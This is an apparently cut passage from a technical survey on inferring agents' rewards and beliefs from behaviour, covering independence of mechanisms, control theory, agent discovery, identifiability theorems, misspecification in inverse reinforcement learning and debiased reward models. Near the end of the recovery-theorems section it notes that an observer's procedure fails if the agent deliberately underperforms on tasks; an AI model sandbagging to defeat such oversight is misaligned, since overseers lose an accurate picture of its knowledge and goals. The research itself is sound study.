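Janzing and colleagues use independence to derive a version of the law that entropy does not decrease, in a setting where the states are visible. They assume that a physical system's initial state shares no information with its dynamics, provided the state wasn't prepared using knowledge of the dynamics. Suppose reversible dynamics D turn the state s into D(s). Anyone who knows D can compute either state from the other, so given D, the two have equally short descriptions. By independence, knowing D doesn't shorten the description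 of s. Describing D(s) without D can't take less than describing it with D. The complexity K(D(s)), which is the length of the shortest description of D(s), is therefore at least K(s), up to a constant. They identify this complexity with physical entropy.

They illustrate it with a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, where particles fill a block of 700 by 700 in one corner. Describing this state takes a fixed instruction plus the two side lengths, which need about 19 bits. After the particles have mixed, describing a typical arrangement takes close to a million bits. For the process to run in reverse, the scattered arrangement would have to share nearly all of those bits with the dynamics. An observer who sees both arrangements can therefore infer which came first.

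In another of their examples, particles bounce off an uneven wall, and only their positions afterwards contain information about the wall's shape. A route through the maze likewise contains information about the maze, which is why the observer could reject the planner that merely stored the route. But nobody has a record of the walker's reward function to compare with the route, whereas a physicist has the particles' starting positions.

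Armstrong gave a further reason to treat the two cases differently. With unlimited data and computing power, physicists could predict everything that happens, including the results of experiments nobody has yet run. An observer who knew a person's entire policy would still have to decide what the person wanted. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with an alternative theory that makes the same predictions. Either theory can be used to make them, so nobody needs to know which is correct. The choice between two reward functions that predict the same behaviour does matter, because a helper who acts on the wrong one may do the opposite of what the person wants.

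Kokotajlo answered that physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, and that this requires separating laws from initial conditions. They can put many small systems into different starting states and watch the same law act on each. A law stating only that H happens would then need a separate entry for every experiment. To do the same for preferences, we would have to watch one planner act on several reward functions, but a person whose wants never change provides only one.

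## Proofs about agents whose goal or environment changes

An observer would see only one policy from a person whose wants and circumstances never changed, but people move house, get hungry and hear news. If mechanisms are independent, one can change while the others stay the same, so an event might change what a person believes without changing what they want. The resulting change in behaviour could reveal something that no amount of earlier behaviour would.

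### Estimate first, then act

Control theory, the study of how to steer systems, gives a reason to expect beliefs and goals to be separate mechanisms. Consider a helmsman who keeps a boat on course using an unreliable instrument. In the simplest model, everything is linear and all the noise is Gaussian:

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t

y_t = C x_t + v_t

Here x_t is the boat's distance from its course, u_t is the helmsman's correction, y_t is the instrument's reading, and w_t and v_t are noise from the waves and the instrument. A, B and C are fixed numbers. The helmsman wants to minimise a total cost, which adds up the squared distances from the course and the squared corrections, each with its own weight. The best policy is

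u_t = −K_t x̂_t

where x̂_t is the best estimate of the boat's position from everything the helmsman has seen and done so far. The estimate depends on how the boat moves and how much noise there is, but not on the costs. The multiplier K_t depends on how the boat moves and on the costs, but not on the noise. The helmsman can therefore work out where the boat is without thinking about the goal, and then steer as if the estimate were exact. Control theorists call this the separation principle, and this model the linear-quadratic-Gaussian case.

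The principle doesn't let an observer see an agent's preferences and beliefs separately. Suppose a helmsman is about to make a single correction. Before looking at the instrument, he expects the boat to be on course, with a variance of 4. He thinks the instrument's error also has a variance of 4, so a reading of 10 metres moves his estimate to 5 metres. If the penalty is u²/4 for a correction of u metres and d² for ending up d metres off course, his best correction is 0.8 times his estimate, or 4 metres. A second helmsman has the same initial expectation but thinks the instrument's error has a variance of only 1, so she estimates 8 metres. Her penalty for being off course is the same, but her penalty for a correction is u², so her best correction is half her estimate, which is also 4 metres. The two helmsmen would make the same correction as each other for any reading.

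If both helmsmen get a new, perfect instrument that they trust completely, then at a reading of 10 metres the first corrects by 8 metres and the second by 5. The new instrument reveals the difference in their costs because it changes only their beliefs about the boat's position.

A version of the separation principle holds beyond the linear case. An ideal agent that can't see the state of its environment can assign a probability to each possible state, update these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and choose its actions using only the probabilities and its reward function. The updating rule doesn't depend on the reward, but the beliefs may, because actions affect what the agent sees. A robot with a poor sensor may take a detour past a landmark to find out where it is, and a robot with a different destination would pass different landmarks and learn different things. This doesn't happen in the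 linear-quadratic-Gaussian case, because no action can make the estimate more or less certain.

The principle also describes how an engineer could build an ideal agent, but real agents may work differently. An agent with limited memory does better to model only what matters to it. Most animals keep track of food, mates and predators and know nothing about the minerals in the rocks. Suppose an environment has 1,000 features and an agent tracks only the ten that affect its reward. Specifying those ten takes about 78 bits, and both the agent's beliefs and its reward function contain this information. An observer who required beliefs and goals to share no information would therefore reject the true decomposition. But an observer who learned what the agent knows would have a good clue to what it wants.

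### Policies that respond to changes

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses changes in mechanisms to define agents. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as any plug, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider.

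Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70

so it should go right. If someone moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the probability falls to 0.30 and the mouse should go left. The same happens if the ice changes so that p = 0.25. If both change, the probability is 0.70 again and the mouse should go right. Like Alice's call at the poker table, a move to the right fits two opposite combinations.

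Kenton and colleagues draw such systems as causal graphs in which each ordinary node has an extra node for its mechanism, the rule that produces it. In the mouse's graph, the ordinary nodes are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Their mechanisms are, respectively, the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the location of the cheese. An arrow runs from one mechanism node to another if changing the first changes the second while all the other mechanisms stay fixed. If all the mechanisms were independent, the graph would have no such arrows, but the mouse's graph has two, which run to the policy from the slipperiness of the ice and the location of the cheese.

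A further test distinguishes what the mouse wants as an end from what it wants as a means. Suppose someone gives the mouse the same chance of cheese wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Its response to changes in the cheese doesn't depend on any further effect of the cheese, so the procedure labels getting the cheese as a goal.

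Kenton and colleagues proved that this procedure correctly identifies the decisions in a system and the goals they serve, under several assumptions. These include that agents learn of every change and respond optimally, don't switch between equally good policies for no reason, and don't share goals. If a robot and a person have the same goal, the procedure wrongly identifies them as a single agent.

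Both halves of the independence principle fail for a policy. Moving the cheese changes the mouse's policy, and someone who sees the policy learns something about where the cheese is. Kenton and colleagues therefore warn against using methods that assume independent mechanisms on data that agents helped generate, such as sociological data.

This doesn't mean that preferences and planning are dependent. The planner is the rule that produces the policy from the reward function and the environment. The policy changes when they do, but the rule could stay the same. For example, if two people swapped goals but kept their own planners, both of their policies would change.

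The procedure's arrows also show only that the policy responds, not whether it responds in a helpful direction. A mouse that hated cheese, and always ran to the square where cheese was less likely, would have the same graph as one that liked it. The procedure's labels depend on which variables the observer includes. If the mouse really wants calories and the observer leaves them out, the procedure labels the cheese as the goal.

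### The rewired thermostat

A thermostat set to 20°C sends a signal to a heater whenever the room is colder than that. Suppose someone connects the signal to an air conditioner instead. At 18°C the thermostat signals, the room cools to 17°C, and the thermostat keeps signalling. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses this case to show that the thermostat pursues its target temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed.

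By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it doesn't adapt. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner. The same applies to many programs trained by reinforcement learning. A trained program with a frozen policy may behave the same way when the effects of its actions change, but retraining it in the new environment would produce a different policy.

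To see what adaptation reveals about preferences, we can replace the thermostat with a caretaker who operates the switch by hand. The room is at 18°C, and pressing the switch warms it by one degree. At least four accounts explain why the caretaker presses it. The last column shows what each account predicts the caretaker will do after learning that someone has rewired the switch to cool the room.

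| Account of the caretaker | Before rewiring | After learning that the switch cools |
|---|---|---|
| Wants 20°C, believes the switch heats, picks the best action | presses | doesn't press |
| Wants to be far from 20°C, believes the switch cools, picks the best action | presses | presses |
| Wants to be far from 20°C, believes the switch heats, picks the worst action | presses | doesn't press |
| Wants nothing, presses below 20°C out of habit | presses | presses |

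If the caretaker stops pressing, the observer can reject the second and fourth accounts. The third account, the negated pair, survives because it makes the same prediction as the first in every case. If the caretaker keeps pressing, the observer can reject the first and third, but only if the caretaker believed the news. A caretaker who wants 20°C and didn't believe the news would also keep pressing, much as the thermostat keeps signalling.

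### Recovering rewards from known beliefs

Cao and colleagues give exact conditions under which a change of environment reveals a reward function. They assume that the agent follows the softmax rule, that the observer knows the amount of noise and the discount factor, and that the agent's beliefs about its environment are correct. With one environment, any two reward functions that fit the policy differ by a shaping term, Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s′)]. If both functions also fit the agent's policy in a second environment, their difference must be a shaping term there too. The reward is therefore identifiable, up to an added constant, if the equation

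w(s) − β E₁[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − β̃ E₂[w̃(s′)] for every state and action

has no solutions except those in which w or w̃ is constant. E₁ and E₂ are averages over the next state in the two environments, and β and β̃ are the two discount factors. The condition usually holds if actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments.

The patient from the earlier proofs shows how this works. When ill, the patient takes a pill 80 percent of the time, and the observer knows that the patient expects a 90 percent chance of recovery with the pill and 10 percent without. Let Δ be how much more the patient values being well than being ill, counting future rewards. With a noise level of 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, the difference between the immediate rewards for taking and skipping the pill is

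log(0.8/0.2) − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) × Δ = 1.39 − 0.4Δ

One equation can't determine both the reward difference and Δ. Suppose the pill stops working and the patient knows it. The pill no longer affects the future, so the patient's choices depend only on the immediate rewards. If the patient now takes the pill half the time, the immediate rewards are equal and Δ is 3.47, so the patient was taking the pill to get well. If the patient still takes it 80 percent of the time, the difference in immediate rewards is 1.39 and Δ is zero, so the patient was taking the pill for its own sake.

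A large change in the environment gives a more reliable answer than a small one. If the pill's success rate fell only from 90 to 85 percent, the observer would divide by a difference of 0.05 instead of 0.8, and small errors in the measured frequencies would produce errors in Δ more than ten times as large. Cao and colleagues note that, in general, the stability of the recovered reward depends on how far apart the two environments are in this sense.

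Changing the discount factor can work as well. If it rose to 0.9, meaning the patient cared more about the future, a patient who wants to be well would take the working pill about 93 percent of the time, while one who simply likes the pill would stay at 80 percent. It's hard to change how much someone cares about the future, but an observer could compare two people with the same reward function and different discount factors.

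A deadline can also let an observer identify an agent's reward. Suppose the agent acts for a fixed number of days, the immediate rewards are the same every day, and the observer knows how much the agent values each final state. On the last day, the observer can subtract the known value of what comes next, so the choice shows which action the agent prefers apart from its consequences. Choices on earlier days then show how the agent values the states. Cao and colleagues prove that these choices identify the reward up to a constant if the agent's actions can lead to every state and affect the time spent in each state in enough different ways.

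All these results depend on knowing the agent's beliefs. Suppose the ill patient keeps taking the pill 80 percent of the time after a doctor announces that it no longer works. An observer who assumes the patient believed the doctor will conclude that the patient likes taking the pill. But a patient who wants to be well, and thinks the doctor is wrong, behaves the same way. More announcements would not help if the patient might ignore those too.

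### Recovering beliefs from a known reward

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) work in the opposite direction. They assume that the observer knows the agent's reward function (which they call its utility) and recover a causal model of the environment from the agent's behaviour.

Their method looks for the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a medical program decides whether to prescribe an antibiotic to simulated patients. Prescribing is worth 10 if the infection is bacterial and −2 if it is viral, because of the side effects. Not prescribing is worth 0. The tester wants to know b, the program's probability that an ordinary patient has a bacterial infection. The tester tells the program that each patient is an ordinary one with probability q, and otherwise a patient whose infection the tester has set to be viral. The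 expected value of prescribing is then

10qb − 2(1 − qb) = 12qb − 2

The tester varies q to find the value at which the program starts prescribing. If that value is 1/3, then 12 × (1/3) × b = 2, and b is 0.5. If it is 1/2, b is 1/3. If the program never prescribes, even when all the patients are ordinary, the tester can mix in bacterial infections instead of viral ones.

The tester can also learn what the program treats as cause and effect by repeating this with different interventions. For example, the tester can fix one hidden variable at 0 and solve for the program's probability of another, then do the same with the first variable fixed at 1. If the two probabilities differ, the program treats the first variable as affecting the second.

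Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of a large set of interventions, then in almost all environments an observer can recover the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects the reward, including variables that the agent never sees. The exceptions are environments with special coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of the rewards but not their average. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its reward, and that no single decision is best in every environment.

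An approximate version of the theorem covers agents that make small mistakes. Suppose the medical program makes the wrong choice only when the resulting loss, called its regret, is at most 0.3. If b is 0.5, the program might switch anywhere between q = 0.28 and q = 0.38, and the tester would infer a value of b between 0.43 and 0.59. In general, when the agent's regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it. The theorem also assumes that the tester can see the agent's exact policy under each intervention. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments a tester would need if each one showed only a single action.

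The tester's calculation gives the wrong belief if the assumed reward is wrong. If side effects reduce the reward by 4 instead of 2, the expected value of prescribing is 14qb − 4, and a switch at q = 1/3 means b is 0.86. A cautious program that believes bacterial infections are common therefore switches at the same point as a bolder program that believes they are less common.

The tester can separate these two programs with a second experiment, in which the tester makes each patient's infection bacterial with probability α and viral otherwise, and tells the program α. The program's beliefs about ordinary patients then no longer matter. It switches at α = 1/6 if it assigns side effects a harm of 2 and at α = 2/7 if it assigns them a harm of 4, so the tester can infer the harm relative to the benefit from where it switches. The tester can then use that harm in the first experiment to solve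 for b. Together, the experiments recover both the preference and the belief, but each recovers only one by fixing the other. They also rely on the program accepting the stated probabilities and choosing whatever it expects to be best.

Richens and Everitt's theorem is also limited as a way to learn an agent's beliefs, because it requires the agent to do well in the real environment. It therefore covers only agents whose behaviour is consistent with a nearly correct model. It wouldn't apply to the man who takes a wrong turn in the maze because he has a false belief about one door.

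### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and change the goal. They study an agent that accepts instructions, such as "reach this state, then that one", and assume that it achieves each goal of up to n steps with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible probability. They proved that its policy then determines the probability P of every transition in the environment, with an error of at most

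√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof again uses switch points. Suppose a door opens with some fixed probability each time the agent pushes it. An observer asks the agent to predict whether the door will open at most k times or more than k times in 50 pushes, and then to make that prediction come true. A capable agent picks whichever is more likely. If it changes its choice when k is about 35, the door must open about 70 percent of the time.

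Longer goals give more precise estimates of the transition probabilities. For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201. Even if the agent has only a quarter of the best possible chance of success, the error is at most 0.2 when n is 51. But if all of an agent's goals concern only the next state, its policy may contain no information about the probabilities.

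Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate that the theorem gives for more reliable agents. The original proof covers agents that can see the whole state and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that may see only part of the state and may act at random, and shows that a smaller range of goals is enough.

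Changing an agent's goal reveals less about what it knows than changing its environment. Suppose two features of the environment always change together within a single step. An agent can achieve any goal without knowing which feature affects the other, because a new goal doesn't change how they are related. But if someone intervenes on one feature, the agent has to know whether the other will follow. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

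The theorem also has a version for agents with false beliefs. This version assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, whether or not that model is correct. The method then recovers the agent's model instead of the real probabilities, but the observer still has to know the agent's goal.

### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

The theorems about changing environments assume that the observer has seen the agent's policy after the change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can predict before the change. They assume that the observer knows the agent's reward, that the agent maximises it, and that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer has watched the agent.

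Even then, the observer may be unable to predict a single decision. One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common kinds of patient. Two have healthy blood pressure, and B works for both while A works for only one. The other three have poor blood pressure. Now the AI has to treat patients who are also taking a second drug that makes everyone's blood pressure healthy. Nobody has seen how the last three kinds respond to A or B when their blood pressure is healthy.

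The AI's experience is consistent with two models. In one, B now works for four kinds of patient and A for one, so the AI should choose B. In the other, A works for four kinds and B for two, so the AI should choose A. An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, because both make the same predictions about everything that has happened so far.

Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition for ruling out a decision. When the agent has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out a decision if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of the other decision. Here, B works for at least two kinds of patient, but A might work for as many as four, so the observer can't rule out A. Suppose instead that nine out of ten patients already had healthy blood pressure, and that B worked for eight of those nine and A for three. After the change, B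 would work for at least eight patients in ten and A for at most four, so the observer could rule out A. Prediction is easier when the new environment is more like the old one.

### Why more environments are not enough

Each recovery theorem fixes some of the unknowns in order to solve for another.

| Theorem | What the observer assumes | What the observer recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | The agent learns of every change and responds optimally | Which variables are decisions and which are goals |
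| Cao and colleagues | Correct beliefs, softmax planning, known noise and discounting | The reward, up to a constant |
| Richens and Everitt | A known reward and nearly optimal choices under many interventions | A causal model of what affects the reward |
| Richens and colleagues | Known goals and a minimum rate of success at them | The probability of each transition |

Richens and colleagues describe planning, inverse reinforcement learning and their own result as three versions of one problem, in which any two of the environment, the goal and the policy determine the third. An observer who sees only behaviour has only the policy, and Levine points out that recovering both the goal and the agent's model from it is impossible in principle without further assumptions.

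These assumptions are still needed even if we observe the agent in more environments. An indifferent planner can store a policy for every environment, and each decomposition still has a negated version that fits all of these policies. The impossibility theorem therefore applies to the whole collection of policies as it does to a single policy.

An observer might also require that as few mechanisms as possible change at a time. Suppose the woman in the maze, who used to head for the exit from wherever she started, now heads for the entrance. On the natural account, her reward function has changed and her planner has not. On another, she has no desires, and her planner has changed from searching for the exit to searching for the entrance. Each account involves one change. If someone rebuilds the maze and gives her a new map, neither account involves any change in her. The requirement therefore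 doesn't determine whether her goal belongs in the reward function or the planner, though it does count against a planner that only stores a list of turns, because that planner would have to change with every new maze.

An observer willing to make some assumptions about planning could use the recovery theorems to separate an agent's preferences from its beliefs without asking the agent about either. Richens and colleagues' theorem requires only that the agent succeeds at the goals it receives, whatever its reasons for pursuing them. The observer could therefore set the agent many tasks, work out from its successes what it must know about its environment, and then watch what it does when nobody gives it a task. Once the observer knows the agent's beliefs, Cao and colleagues' theorem could be used to recover the agent's reward from its free choices in two different environments.

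The procedure would fail if the agent deliberately did badly at the tasks, or if it didn't use the same knowledge when choosing freely. The second stage also assumes that the agent tends to choose what it prefers. An agent that consistently chose what it liked least would produce the same data as one with the opposite preferences, so the observer would recover its reward function with the sign reversed.

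## Experiments with simulated agents and learned reward models

Researchers who program an agent know its reward function and its planner, so they can check an inferred preference against the truth. They can also give one planner many different reward functions.

### Learning a planner from behaviour

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether an observer could learn an agent's biases from its behaviour. Their simulated agents moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty, and a move sometimes sent the agent sideways. Two of the five biased agents gave too much weight to nearby rewards. The "naive" one could be diverted by a smaller reward on the way to a larger one, while the "sophisticated" one anticipated this and took a detour to avoid it. A "myopic" agent planned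 only a few steps ahead. The "overconfident" and "underconfident" agents had false beliefs about how often moves went wrong. Shah and colleagues also simulated an optimal agent and a noisy version of each of the six.

The observer modelled the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Training can adjust the network, the rewards, or both. The rewards and walls differed between grids, but the network had to plan in the same way in all of them. This constraint uses part of the independence principle.

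Shah and colleagues recognised that this assumption does not rule out the negated pair, and they tried two ways of excluding it. In the first, the observer knew the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids, learned the planner from those, and inferred the rewards in the remaining 1,000. In the second, the observer knew no rewards but assumed that the agent was close to optimal. The observer first trained the network to copy an optimal agent on simulated grids, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the biased agent.

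The score is the reward an optimal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| Observer's planner | Six agents without noise | Six noisy agents | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal agent | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes a rational agent with noise | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, learned from grids with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
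| Network, learned with the rewards from a near-optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Network, learned with the rewards from a random start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner, assumes an optimal agent | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. Most of the gain came from working out whether the agent was noisy, and little came from discovering biases. When the agents had no noise, the learned planners did no better than a network that assumed an optimal agent. For the overconfident agent, for example, the learned planner that started near-optimal scored 86.7 percent and the network that assumed optimality scored 87.5 percent, so there is no sign that the observer separated the agent's false belief from its preferences.

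The clearest success was with the noisy naive and sophisticated agents. The observer that knew some rewards scored 98.5 and 98.8 percent on these agents, compared with 77.3 and 74.5 percent for an observer that assumed they were rational with noise. Learning the planner without any known rewards brought almost no improvement on either agent.

Using a network as the planner also lowered scores, because a network only approximates good planning. For the optimal agent, an exact planner scored 98.1 percent, while the two learned planners scored 86.9 and 88.5 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Their figures support this for agents without noise, where the exact planner did better even though its assumption of optimality was wrong for five of the six agents. With noisy agents, the same wrong assumption lowered scores much more than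 approximate planning did.

With the random start, nothing excluded the wrong decompositions, and the inferred rewards were nearly worthless. Even so, its planner and rewards together predicted the agents' moves better than any other method did. For the optimal agent, they predicted 72.4 percent of moves in grids with new walls, compared with 63.6 percent for the near-optimal start. The exact planner, which had recovered almost all of the true reward, predicted only 25.7 percent, partly because many squares have several equally good moves. An observer who chose between these methods by how well they predicted behaviour would therefore have picked the one that inferred the rewards least accurately. Using one planner across thousands of grids makes it hard to store a separate route for each, but it evidently doesn't force the inferred rewards to be right.

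### Recovering mechanisms from mixed data

Neural networks can sometimes separate independent mechanisms without labels. *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* describes an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The researchers altered each image in one of ten ways, by shifting it in one of eight directions, reversing its light and dark areas, or adding noise. Ten networks, called experts, then had to learn to undo the alterations from a mix of all the altered images, without being told which alteration each image had undergone.

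The experts competed to repair each image. Another network, trained on a separate set of unaltered digits, scored how much each expert's result looked like a real digit, and only the expert with the best score learned from that image. An expert that was slightly better at removing noise would therefore win more noisy images and become better still. That improvement didn't help it to shift digits, so the experts tended to specialise.

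In seven of ten runs, each expert learned to undo exactly one alteration. In the other three, one expert learned two and another learned none. A standard program that recognises digits got about 99 percent of the original images right and about 40 percent of the altered ones. It did almost as well on the repaired images as on the originals. The experts also worked on letters from alphabets they had never seen. Success depended on the starting point, as it did for Shah and colleagues. The experts first learned to leave images unchanged, and when the researchers skipped this step, only one run in ten went reasonably well.

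The method never measures whether the mechanisms are independent. It relies on their independence and on two features of the data that planners and rewards lack. The first is that only one mechanism altered each image, so an expert could learn from images that the other mechanisms had not altered. A planner and a reward function produce every action together, and the researchers left simultaneous mechanisms to future work. The trained experts could undo three successive alterations, but only when someone specified which three.

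Second, the judge had seen unaltered digits. Reversing light and dark resembles negating a reward function, since neither version is simpler than the other. The networks could tell which version was correct only because they had normal digits for comparison. As few as 64 were enough, and they didn't have to be the originals of the altered images. The equivalent for preferences would be a collection of true human reward functions, even ones belonging to other people. Shah and colleagues' observer had something similar in the grids with known rewards, but nobody has such a collection for real people.

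### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

An observer who can't learn the planner has to assume one and hope that small errors do little harm. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives mostly encouraging results, while two papers by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate are much more pessimistic.

Hong and colleagues first prove that, when actions are continuous, for any record of behaviour there is a possible person who chooses almost exactly as the observer's model predicts, but whose reward function the observer gets badly wrong. In their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines which numbers are rewarding. If θ is below 0.001, the person has a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick from a tiny interval around the number in the record. The choice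 is therefore strong evidence that θ is below 0.001, but an observer who doesn't know about the quirk infers whatever θ makes that number rewarding. They consider such cases unlikely, because the quirk has to coincide with the recorded action.

Their main theorem makes two further assumptions. The data must fit one reward function best, and the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards by at least some amount c in every direction as the reward parameters change. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most

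(2/c) × D

where D is the average divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's, and is zero when they match. Halving the divergence therefore halves the largest possible error.

Hong and colleagues tested this in three small gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The simulated players underestimated how often moves went wrong, gave too little weight to the future, misjudged the power of the engines or were still learning the game. The researchers also recorded ten people playing and trained a program to imitate them. They then gave the observer models of the player ranging from near-optimal play to this imitation. In every case, the inferred reward improved as the model became more accurate. But the observer had to infer only one number, either the value of reaching a goal or the position of the landing pad.

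Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow the reward function to take any form. They find that an observer who assumes a softmax model will infer a reward function with the correct best policies even if the agent does not follow that model, as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. This condition covers many kinds of noise, but not a procrastinator who usually makes the worse choice. The observer must also know the discount factor and the transition probabilities that the agent plans with. An observer who is wrong about either may infer the wrong best policy.

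Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how far an inferred reward function can be from the true one when the model of the agent is slightly wrong. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank policies, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for opposite ones. They prove that no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5 if there is any error, however small, in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. An agent with false beliefs acts on the transition probabilities it believes in, so even a tiny mistake about its beliefs removes the guarantee.

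The patient who takes a pill 80 percent of the time when ill shows how both sets of results can be true. The patient wants to be well, trusts the pill and has a discount factor of 0.5. Suppose the observer assumes 0.49 instead. If the observer knows that the reward depends only on health, they infer that being well is worth about 3.1 more than being ill, which is close to the true figure of 3.0.

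If the reward can take any form, the same behaviour also fits a patient who gets a reward of 441 for taking the pill when ill, 47 for skipping it, and −560 whenever they are well. With a discount factor of 0.49, the reward for taking the pill and the later penalty for being well almost cancel, which produces exactly the observed behaviour. With the true factor of 0.5, the penalty counts for slightly more, and the best policy is never to take the pill when ill. A helper who relied on this reward function would keep the patient ill. If the observer had used the correct discount factor, taking the pill when ill would have been the best policy under every reward function that fitted the behaviour.

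Hong and colleagues' assumptions exclude this case. When several reward functions produce the same behaviour, changing one into another does not change the action probabilities, so no positive c satisfies their condition and the theorem does not bound the error. Skalse and Abate also note that restricting the possible reward functions can remove some of their negative results. Which result applies in practice depends on how much the observer knows about the form of the reward and on which candidate the algorithm selects. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that some methods choose arbitrarily among the rewards that fit, while others average over them using a prior. A method that favoured small rewards would be unlikely to select the reward function in which the patient dreads recovery.

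The two groups also measure errors differently. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 50.1 percent of the time. An observer with a slightly wrong model could infer a faint preference for coffee. This mistake is tiny in Hong and colleagues' measure, which compares the parameters directly, but it is the largest possible error in Skalse and Abate's, which ignores how strong a preference is. If the person is nearly indifferent, an observer who brings the wrong drink does little harm. If the person cares a lot but chooses very noisily, the reversal matters. The choices alone can't distinguish these cases.

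Changing the situation may help where improving the model doesn't. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies users who update their beliefs correctly but from distorted experiences, as in confirmation bias. It proves that when the distortion is constant, biased and unbiased users can be impossible to tell apart by their actions, however long the observer watches. When the distortion depends on what the user already believes, a series of trials with no reward is enough to distinguish them.

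### Reward models trained on human comparisons

Companies that train language models often use a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they will prefer. The standard version assumes that people choose between two answers by the softmax rule. Under this rule, if a person picks a false answer because they believe it, the model learns a higher reward for that answer, so it mixes the person's beliefs with their preferences. Recent work tries to separate the features people care about from those that merely accompany them, such as length or flattery.

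Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar tested how much this depends on the data. In one experiment, they scored answers for truthfulness and instruction-following, and set the true reward to one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. They trained reward models on data in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees, then tested them on new answers for which the correlation was negative.

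| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Ordinary test accuracy barely changed, so it did little to reveal the problem. The correlation in the full source data set was 0.63.

Their other experiment used two groups of simulated users, one judging answers by helpfulness and the other by harmlessness. When each group saw only its own type of question, all three models scored just below 55 percent on the other type, where guessing would score 50. One of these models had a separate output for each objective, and another also learned to remove information about which objective the user had. Both designs helped once the training data included some users of each kind judging each type of question. All three models were given every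 user's objective, which a real system would have to infer.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to make the separation inside the model. Their method, CausalRM, divides the model's internal description of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one of them. A second predictor estimates people's choices from the other part, and training removes whatever makes accurate estimates possible. A penalty also limits how much information the reward part can hold.

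To test CausalRM, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of preferred answers and 20 percent of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. A standard reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than after training on unaltered data, while CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower. On ordinary data, CausalRM beat the best rival by an average of 1.2 to 2.6 points.

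It isn't clear why CausalRM resisted the phrase so well. The phrase predicted people's choices in training, so a method that moves everything predictive into the first part should have put the phrase there too. The limit on information may have kept it out, but nothing in the training objective marks the phrase as irrelevant, because the objective is based on what predicts people's choices, whether or not it causes them.

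CARD, the method introduced in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025), requires someone to name and measure the unwanted attribute, such as whether an answer contains a flattering phrase. It then divides the hidden features of an answer into those that depend on this attribute and those that don't, and penalizes any remaining statistical dependence between the attribute and the second group. Only the second group determines the reward. Ng and colleagues prove that unlimited data would be enough to identify this group as a whole, provided that changes in the attribute affect the other features enough.

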